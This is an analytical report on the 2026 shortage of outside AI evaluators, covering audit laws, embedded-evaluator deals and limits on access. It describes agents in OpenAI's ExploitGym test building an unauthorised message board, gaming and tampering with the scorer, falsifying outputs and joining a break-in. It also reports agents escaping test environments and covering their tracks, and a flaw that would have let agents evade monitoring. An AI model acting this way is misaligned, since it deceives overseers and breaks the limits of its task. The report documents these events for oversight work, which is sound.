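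METR's report to supporters for March to June 2026 gives a more positive account of its hiring, crediting "strong interest from candidates" for a successful round of recruitment. METR hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and policy staff. The two accounts have different audiences. An organisation reporting to donors wants to show that it has used their money well, while a chief executive speaking to the press may hope to attract good engineers. Both accounts can also be true, since an organisation can attract many applicants and still find few who pass its tests. METR's *Careers* page describes coding tests, take-home work and interviews, often followed by a trial of about two days in the office.

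Some of METR's staff growth did not increase the total number of evaluators, because the people it hired were already in the field. In the same round, METR hired contractors full-time who were already working on its infrastructure. By November its technical staff included Ryan Greenblatt, who had done much of his earlier work at Redwood Research, another of the small organisations that examine developers' safety claims.

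Competition from developers is the obvious reason for the shortage, and salaries explain only part of it. METR says its base pay is competitive with the top AI companies', and its advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* gives a range of $250,000 to $450,000, with much more for exceptional researchers. But a nonprofit can't offer shares, and Anthropic's recent stock-market flotation made shares a much larger part of what an evaluator gives up by not joining a developer. Developers can also offer more computing power and a chance to work on the newest models every day.

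So in one sense METR does lack money. It could probably attract some of the people it wants by paying several times as much, but this would cause resentment among its existing staff and require more money from donors every year. Barnes's claim is right at the salaries METR is prepared to pay, which are already very high for a nonprofit.

The claim also doesn't describe the whole field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "is money", because nobody has settled who should pay evaluators. A new organisation with ideas as good as METR's may not attract the large donors that METR's reputation brings in. ChinaTalk's discussion refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". A donor who wants more evaluators might do more good by funding a second such organisation than by adding to METR's reserves.

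Hiring can go quickly when the work needs more common skills. Far more engineers can test how well a model reads a contract than can tell whether it is hiding its ability to do AI research. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for tasks in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million, according to CNBC.

### Two model evaluations in ten months

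METR's published work gives a rough idea of how much an organisation of this size can do. By 23 October 2026, METR had listed two evaluations of particular models for that year: GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It had listed nine for 2025, including three of Chinese models that it tested without the developers' involvement.

Over the same ten months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google introduced at least 12 frontier models:

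- OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.
- Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.
- Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro.

METR therefore published a full evaluation of about one in six. It also published time horizons for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos Preview, so five of the 12 models have at least one substantial METR measurement. The UK institute tested some of the others, so many of these models got some outside scrutiny. Still, METR described even its work on Opus 5.5 as preliminary. METR (2026) used five tasks, looked mainly at AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

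The fall from nine evaluations to two was only partly due to a shortage of staff, as METR had also changed its approach. It argued in its June report that periodic assessments of a whole company were a more promising way to assess misalignment risk than testing each model at release. Its list for 2026 has five other assessments, up from two in 2025. They include reviews of two Anthropic risk reports, an attack on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

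The largest of the five, the *Frontier Risk Report*, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. A report like this covers more ground than several single-model evaluations, so a simple count understates METR's output.

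The new kind of work needs more people for longer. METR's November update on the capabilities of public models names 11 contributors, eight of whom were among the 25 technical staff on METR's website that month. Six METR employees were also working at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six were technical staff and none worked on the update, the two projects occupied more than half of METR's technical team.

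The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how few people can end up handling a large case. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over several days. CNBC reports that two METR employees and one contractor worked on METR's part of the investigation, which also involved Redwood Research and relied partly on AI to analyse the records.

### Shared contractors and shared errors

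With so few evaluators, several developers often depend on the same one. Suppose a contractor has a 10% chance of building a test that misses an important capability. If two developers use different contractors whose errors are independent, the chance that both get a faulty test is 1%. If both buy the same test from one contractor, the chance is 10%, and their matching results can look like confirmation even though both depend on the same mistake.

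Irregular works for OpenAI and has written with the UK institute about computing budgets in cyber tests. Meta and Google both had incidents in tests run with the firm. Anthropic also had incidents in its own cyber evaluations in 2026, but the similarity doesn't show that Irregular was involved. The Meta and Google incidents show why a contractor's other clients need to hear about a fault quickly. A nondisclosure agreement with one developer can prevent that, unless the contract makes an exception for safety problems. The two incidents don't show that Irregular is careless, because a firm that runs a large share of the industry's most dangerous tests will probably have a large share of its accidents.

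METR is even more central. It has assessed four leading developers and advised companies on the safety policies that others now judge them by. It gives the EU AI Office technical help with loss-of-control risks, and the UK institute is both a partner and a funder. METR built Hawk, its platform for running large evaluations, on the UK institute's software, and at least one government unit uses Hawk. Evaluations by METR and by a government institute may therefore share tasks, software and assumptions.

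Errors in widely used methods have already affected several developers' results at once. METR's curve-fitting error raised its time-horizon estimates for strong models from every company until March 2026. METR published the correction, but a less open organisation might not have, and no rival had its own large set of timed tasks that could expose the error.

Concentrating the work in a few evaluators also has benefits. An evaluator that works with four developers can notice when one has weaker monitoring than the others, and can apply lessons from one company's accident to protect the rest. After the break-ins of 2026, METR did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. Ten inexperienced firms would each have to learn to run such a check. But the field needs at least two strong groups for each major risk, with separately built tests,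 so that people can tell a real finding from one group's mistake.

### What governments are starting to require

Lawmakers have begun to give these scarce evaluators a legal role. Many American proposals refer to them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses to check AI companies. Earlier attempts to require outside audits mostly failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before their governor signed it. According to Irwin, this changed quickly in 2026.

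| Measure | Status in November 2026 | What outsiders would do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Passed in July 2026, with annual audits from 2028 | Check whether companies keep their own safety promises |
| California's two laws | Signed in September 2026 | Work within a state framework for IVOs and appear in a registry of AI auditors |
| Massachusetts' Mass Wins Act | Before the state legislature | Audit compliance every year and evaluate models for catastrophic risk about every four months |
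| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, unlikely to pass this Congress | Judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Work with companies as an external auditor or evaluator |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Evaluate models for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |

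The measures differ greatly in how many specialists they require. An audit in Illinois requires a competent team to read a company's policy, gather evidence of what the company did and compare the two. A company that promises weak tests and runs them can pass. The Massachusetts bill would require someone to find out how dangerous the models are. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, told Irwin that continuous auditing is "a really intensive ask", though she did not think the difficulty insurmountable.

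A rough calculation shows the scale. If *D* developers each need *E* evaluations a year, and each evaluation takes *m* person-months, the number of full-time evaluators is

*N* = *D* × *E* × *m* / 12.

Apollo Research's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. If every evaluation took that much work, evaluating five developers three times a year would require 5 × 3 × 24 / 12, or 30 full-time people. That is more than METR's listed technical staff, and Apollo's project covers only the risk that models act covertly against their developers. Adding 30 people each for biology, cyber and AI research would bring the total to 120. The real number could be lower, since later evaluations might go faster once a team knows the company, but this estimate leaves out the people needed to manage the teams or build new tests between assignments.

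In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's placement at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell's firm sells security services and has an interest in larger audits, but his point about volume is sound, because evaluators who can see what employees see must read a great deal of it before they know what to test.

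#### The European exception

The EU Code's rule on external evaluation is the most explicit about a shortage of evaluators. A company that signs the Code agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It may skip this step if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe for that risk. It may also skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

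Without this exception, a shortage of virologists could keep a harmless model off the European market, or push companies to hire anyone willing to sign a report. But a developer that offers low pay, strict secrecy and little time may attract no good evaluators, and could then claim the exception anyway. The AI Office could limit this by asking what terms the developer offered and why candidates turned them down. If several companies reported the same gap, the Office would also learn which specialists Europe most needs to train.

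### Accreditation, and a warning from credit ratings

The usual remedy for a market with many unknown auditors is accreditation, in which an official body certifies that an auditor meets a standard. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, asks policymakers to prioritize a framework of skills and competencies for people who assess AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* also identifies a lack of qualified and credentialed auditors, and notes that nobody has settled what score against an audit standard should pass.

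Accreditation doesn't directly create skill, but it can increase the supply of evaluators over time, because students and employers know what to aim for and a new firm can prove itself without ten years of reputation. But officials under pressure to have enough auditors by the legal deadline may set the standard low enough for the people already available to meet it. Companies may then choose the cheapest or most lenient accredited auditor.

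Credit rating agencies went wrong in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated securities that banks had assembled from home loans. The banks paid for the ratings and could take their business to a competitor. The agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the United States at once. In 2006, Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of those securities, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

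The American securities regulator officially recognized all three agencies. This made matters worse in one respect, because investors and financial rules relied on the ratings as if somebody had checked the method behind them. The agencies had a reason to be lenient because the issuers paid them, but changing who paid would not have corrected the assumption about house prices or given analysts enough time for 30 securities a day.

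AI evaluation has similar weaknesses. There are few firms, their methods are unproven, they have more work than their staff can do, and some are paid by the companies they evaluate. Anthropic funds Faculty's placement directly, citing the urgency of the work, but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom developed the IVO proposal, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

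Unlike banks, which needed a high rating to sell their securities, most AI developers can still release a model without outside approval. Evaluators therefore have less influence today, but companies also have less reason to shop around for a lenient one. That reason will become much stronger once a licence or a defence against lawsuits depends on a clean audit.

#### An overseer of the auditors

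In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects financial auditors, and several proposals would create an equivalent for AI. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes a standing board for audit standards to replace voluntary self-audits, which companies often ignore. A law that fixed a benchmark in 2024 would already require a useless test, whereas a board can withdraw a test once models saturate it.

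A draft federal bill gives this role to CAISI. According to *Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit?*, an explainer from the software company Airia, CAISI would receive $100 million a year to write standards and oversee the licensed auditors. That is ten times the sum ChinaTalk mentioned. The auditors could not have a direct business relationship with the company they examine, which is a stricter rule than the credit agencies ever faced.

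The same draft would protect auditors from civil liability for their conclusions. This would encourage new firms to enter, since one lawsuit from a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could ruin them, but it would also remove a reason to be careful. Protecting only auditors who followed the standard and disclosed their doubts would keep most of the benefit. Airia's main complaint is that the draft doesn't specify what evidence an auditor needs to find a company compliant, so two licensed firms could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

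An overseer also needs experts, and it would have to recruit them from the people who now do evaluations. If CAISI hired 30 experienced evaluators to inspect the auditors, there might be few good auditors left. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the evaluations itself until enough private organisations existed. Officials would then learn the work before judging how others do it, though the government would also struggle to match developers' pay.

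### Large consultancies and new recruits

Accounting and consulting firms could supply far more people than any nonprofit. They know how to collect evidence, keep it confidential and document how they reached a conclusion. Accenture's Faculty is already placing staff at Anthropic. *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, an article from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, quotes the view that anyone who assesses an AI system should at least have used such systems and helped to build one. It also describes an EY programme, Client Zero, that gives staff outside AI development some experience of assembling an AI product.

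Helping to build an office assistant is poor preparation for judging whether a model could help someone make a new pathogen, but reasonable preparation for checking whether a developer logged its incidents, ran the tests it promised and told its board about the results. It makes sense for consultancies to take on the Illinois kind of audit so that specialists can spend their time on the models. The risk is that the public will treat both kinds of work as the same thing. The press could give more weight to a clean compliance audit from a famous firm than to concerns raised in a technical report by a little-known nonprofit.

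Consultancies also sell other services to technology companies, so they could lose more than one contract over a critical audit. An outsider would struggle to detect a developer's threat to move its tax or consulting work elsewhere.

The institutions needed to support this larger profession exist in early form. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, lists a British government roadmap with funded pilots, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and an International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, and notes that Virginia has studied what an IVO would need to operate credibly. Brown writes for BABL AI, which sells audits. The claim in his title is fair, but a general framework for auditing AI does not include the technical tests that would show whether a particular model is dangerous.

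Training newcomers as specialists takes longer. A short course can teach a good programmer to run an existing evaluation, but judgement about suspicious results comes from practice with someone who has seen many of them. If each experienced evaluator can train one newcomer to full usefulness each year, the workforce can at best double annually. Fifty specialists at the end of 2026 would become 100 a year later, as the first Illinois audits approach, and 200 at the end of 2028. Teaching would also leave experienced evaluators less time for evaluations.

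People who already work at AI companies wouldn't need that training. ChinaTalk's panel discussed "jury duty for AI researchers". If this meant researchers took turns evaluating companies other than their own, it could add hundreds of qualified people within months. Developers would object to showing their methods to a competitor's staff, and researchers who expect to change jobs might hesitate to criticise a future employer. Giving researchers paid leave and barring them for a year or two from joining the company they evaluated would reduce both problems but not remove them.

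### Using AI to evaluate AI

If qualified people are scarce and models are getting better at research, evaluators could have models do some of the work. AI already helps with the engineering. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described signs that recent models speed up software developers considerably, whereas early-2025 models had slowed experienced developers down. The exact size of the gain is unclear, partly because some developers refused to join the trial if it meant working without AI.

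Models have been much less useful for deciding what to test. When models designed AI evaluations for METR's November update, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task with no automatic way to check the answer. METR's staff might have been strict because they were judging possible replacements for their own work, but strictness alone probably doesn't explain why they found no useful designs at all.

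Work that only people can do limits how much automation can increase the existing workforce's output. Suppose that designing tests takes 40% of an evaluator's time, building and checking them takes 50%, and running them takes 10%, as Apollo Research estimates. If AI makes everything except design five times as fast, the whole job takes 0.4 + 0.6/5, or 52% of the original time, and each evaluator can do about 1.9 times as much. Even if everything except design took no time, each evaluator could do at most 2.5 times as much. The split between designing and building is invented, but any large share of work that can't be automated will set a similar limit.

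A doubling would still be worth having, because it would match a year of the fastest plausible training programme without adding salaries. The gain could grow suddenly if a later model could design good evaluations, but by then models would probably also be better at AI research, so there would be more to evaluate.

Automation can also introduce shared errors. If every evaluator uses the same two or three models to write tasks and mark answers, their results will share those models' blind spots, however many organisations sign the reports. METR uses automated monitors to look for cheating and deliberate underperformance, and it found in experiments that a monitor's accuracy depends on how capable it is relative to the model being monitored. Evaluators therefore need very capable monitors to test very capable models, and the most capable monitor available may come from the developer of the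 model being tested.

Evaluators also get much of their computing from the companies they examine. METR uses its free tokens for engineering and research as well as for tests. An organisation that replaced half its engineers with donated computing would save money, but would find it harder to continue if a developer withdrew the donation after a critical report. Governments could remove that pressure fairly cheaply by paying for evaluators' computing, which is easier to obtain at short notice than experienced evaluators.

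## What can outside evaluators check with the time and access they get?

Outside evaluators usually get days or weeks with a nearly finished model before its release. The developer sets the terms, and evaluators use the model through a connection that limits how much text it can process per minute, a limit they often share with other testers. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4 and lets outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, evasion of oversight, offensive cyber skills and planning laboratory work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 evaluation in which Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release versions and other recent OpenAI models.

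Even a short test can show that a model has a capability, but each of these limits makes it harder to rule one out.

### What each limit prevents

Lack of time mainly restricts elicitation. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's concern that its tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were rushed compared with its tests of earlier models such as o1. METR expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores. It also said that testing capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

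A rate limit can have the same effect. If an evaluator runs *K* tasks with *A* attempts each, every attempt uses *B* tokens, and the connection allows *R* tokens per minute, the test takes

days = *K* × *A* × *B* / (1,440 × *R*).

Running 100 tasks, with six attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt, would take a little over 10 days at a hypothetical rate limit of 2 million tokens per minute. If other testers used half of that allowance, it would take almost 21 days. An evaluator who shares the connection and has only two weeks could reduce the token limit to 2.5 million per attempt and finish in about a day. But in the UK institute's cyber tests, using so few tokens cut the leading models' measured time horizon to about a seventh.

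What evaluators can check also depends on which version of the model they get. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. An early version gives evaluators more time, but the developer may keep training it after they finish. A final candidate is closer to what the public will use, but by then the company has probably planned its launch, and evaluators have little time to confirm any problem they find.

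Evaluators can't answer some questions just by querying the model, however much time they have. They need the training data to check whether it included their test questions, and the raw chain of thought to check whether the model reasoned about being tested. They need internal records to learn how the model behaves when the developer's staff use it. They also need to talk to those staff, who know which records exist.

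Evaluators don't want to show a developer their questions, which could end up in training data, and developers don't want to hand over a model's weights. AVERI, the nonprofit that designs audit standards, has run a test with Google that kept the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the evaluator. This approach suits a fixed set of questions but would help much less with an investigation, where evaluators don't know in advance what they will need to see.

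### Looking inside the company

Evaluators can learn more by reading a developer's internal documents. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could find gaps in Anthropic's argument from this material, but it still depended on the company for the underlying figures.

Four companies gave METR broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They supplied their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved what METR could disclose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the public report documented 44 incidents in which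 agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped their test environments, fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. An evaluator who could only query a model could not have found most of these incidents, although the total also depends on what the companies noticed and recorded.

In the summer of 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined a single question in more depth, spending three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had them accompanied on site and that their OpenAI-issued computers never left the building. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI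 said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

Two people found serious problems in three weeks, which is a good argument for narrow, deep access. The publication terms were much worse. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether missing information should make them trust its conclusions less.

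Miles Brundage, who directs AVERI, and colleagues proposed a scale for comparing such arrangements in January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit of one system, at level 1, to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, at level 4. Nothing described here comes close to level 4. The ordinary pre-release test belongs at level 1 at best, since the evaluator sees one model briefly and has to take the developer's word for much of the rest. The *Frontier Risk Report* was broader because it looked at whole companies, but METR still worked largely from information the companies had chosen to provide.

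### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The best-documented outside investigation so far concerns a dangerous-capability evaluation that went wrong. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that require a model to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain hidden text. Some of the tasks were impossible, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

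Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour for METR. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the same title, it began when one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and, on 8 July, set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Other agents, each supposedly isolated, found and started using the board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark.

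The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to tamper with the scorer or the records of their own actions, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. After one agent found a way in, hundreds of others used it within hours, and about 700 eventually took part. The reason they gave most often in their chains of thought was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

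The evaluation was meant to measure how well models could attack software inside a closed environment. Once the agents had a general cheat, the scores were useless for this. But the transcripts showed how capable the agents were when hundreds of them worked together, which OpenAI had not set out to test. Nobody had planned for evaluators to study this, so outsiders saw the transcripts only because OpenAI invited them in afterwards.

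### Six days in OpenAI's offices

OpenAI first planned for the three investigators to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and could talk to some OpenAI staff. METR took no payment.

Three people worked for six days. If they had split up the transcripts and done nothing but read them for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each one, far too little to follow a long run. Their report called a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available. They relied instead on AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The computing would have cost about $400,000 at public prices, and OpenAI covered it.

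Sol made significant mistakes. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the main problem was that the AI analysis "was very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own reasoning. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code changes with a harmless-sounding description. The analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first might have been too critical, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan.

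The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed a lie. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thought it would become a real possibility with future models. Using a different company's model as the investigator would have reduced the risk that it shared the tendencies of the models under investigation. But that model might still have been credulous, and OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its internal records.

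#### What they could and could not establish

The report is strong on what the agents did that week and what they wrote about it. The investigators could reconstruct how the agents organised themselves, check claims against the transcripts and quote from them. They found deliberately falsified command outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the ones they saw were easy to spot. They also looked for signs that the agents had altered the underlying records and found only failed attempts. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

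The outside investigators could say little about the rest of the incident because OpenAI had limited their work to one week of events. The agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI's terms also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. OpenAI published its own 38-page report, which covered the full two months in less depth, but the outside investigators did not see it before publication and had not agreed to check it.

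They also could not run experiments on the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether small changes in the instructions would have stopped the agents, or whether the agents would have gone further if they had needed to.

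In July, METR explained what a full investigation would need. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they would have been willing to do worse, and what in their training produced the behaviour. To answer those questions, investigators need to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The August investigation gave good answers about deception and coordination but almost none about causes. This gap matters to anyone deciding whether the next model is safe to train, because a developer can block one message board without changing whatever led the agents to build it.

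### Embedded evaluators, autumn 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access to some or all of what employees can see. The evaluator can follow a model through training, instead of testing one finished model, and ask how the company made its decisions.

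Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first agreement, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR and said the company wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, including details it could not publish. OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November.

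The table draws on these announcements, on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms that thezvi quotes.

| Arrangement | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Announced as comparable to an employee's, but more limited than METR's in October | More limited rights than METR's |
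| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with office space, company computers and roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see. No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
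| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers. Six people, four months | Selected models and training versions, training data, monitoring records, pre-approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought, plus selected tests and transcripts | Controls its own report, but OpenAI can redact, and results on internal-only models stay private |
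| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitoring system | Training versions, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Reports to follow |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Researchers placed at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

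Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, apart from redactions they can openly dispute. Those in the highest tier, so far only METR, have the same publication rights and access like an employee's. SecureBio, the only evaluator dedicated to biological weapons, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

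Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. METR uses its own funds at Anthropic, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported in September, when the two were still negotiating. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and workspace.

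### Capability or alignment?

None of OpenAI's four agreements focuses mainly on testing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They examine whether a model tends to misbehave and whether anyone would notice. Evaluations of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity capabilities still depend on the older kind of test, with short deadlines and limited access. At Anthropic, SecureBio reviews what the company has written about its biological tests, Faculty will evaluate and red-team models, and METR examines risks more broadly, including research automation.

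OpenAI's emphasis is reasonable for models that have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, because their safety depends on their propensities and the safeguards. But a novice's chance of making a biological weapon doesn't depend on whether the model schemes against its developer, so assessments of scheming can't make up for a weak biology test.

Apollo Research will assess four claims about models' behaviour, which is much harder to examine than a task is to score. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

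The last two claims depend on each other. If monitoring catches each attempt with probability *d*, and there were *k* independent attempts, the chance that it caught none of them is

(1 − *d*)^*k*.

A monitor that catches 90% of attempts has a 0.1% chance of missing all three, while one that catches 30% has about a 34% chance. A clean record is therefore good evidence only if somebody has measured how well the monitoring works. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found during the summer are a reason to settle the claim about detection first. Apollo's plan covers training incentives in one report and tests, internal use and detection in another.

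OpenAI's reinforcement learning run produces too many records for METR's staff to find rare misbehaviour reliably by reading a random sample. If serious misbehaviour appeared in one of every 10,000 training records, staff who read 1,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. They would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. METR will have to use AI to search the records, as it did in August, and can then read the suspicious ones itself. It can decide where to look within the run without relying on OpenAI, but the agreement covers only that run and doesn't extend to models trained differently.

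Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an audit. Its interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, will help OpenAI find and correct problems during training. This could make models safer without giving the public much independent evidence. thezvi describes the arrangement as a lot like contract work, and repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

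### "Employee-like access"

The main complaint about OpenAI's programme is that it gives evaluators less access than Altman promised. In September, he said they would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Transluce, one of the four evaluators, writes that its access is not comparable to that.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

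That rule could deter the employees whose information matters most. Someone who believes a manager ignored a warning may not want the company to know about the conversation. An approved list also favours people whose work OpenAI already considers relevant, but Von Arx said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off during part of a training run. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs. If no logs existed, it would need OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, a real risk when outsiders spend only a few months in a complicated company, but it also gives OpenAI the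 most control over what Apollo can publish where OpenAI's written records are poorest.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

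This reply is partly fair, since a six-week project on alignment tests doesn't need every message in the company, and the summer pilot found real flaws with access to one system. Developers also have secrets to protect, and CNA mentions their fear that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators and the work itself but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

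The absence of standards is a weaker excuse. Anthropic also noted it in September, and a month later gave METR access close to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI could have done something similar without waiting for a standard. No standard was generally accepted in November, but at least one set of detailed conditions was already public.

### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run or work for evaluators such as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so they have an interest in generous terms, but they also know from experience which restrictions hinder evaluations.

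The letter has five conditions: evaluators should be independent, there should be several of them with different expertise, they should be open about their methods and terms, companies should not be able to retaliate, and access should match that of highly privileged employees.

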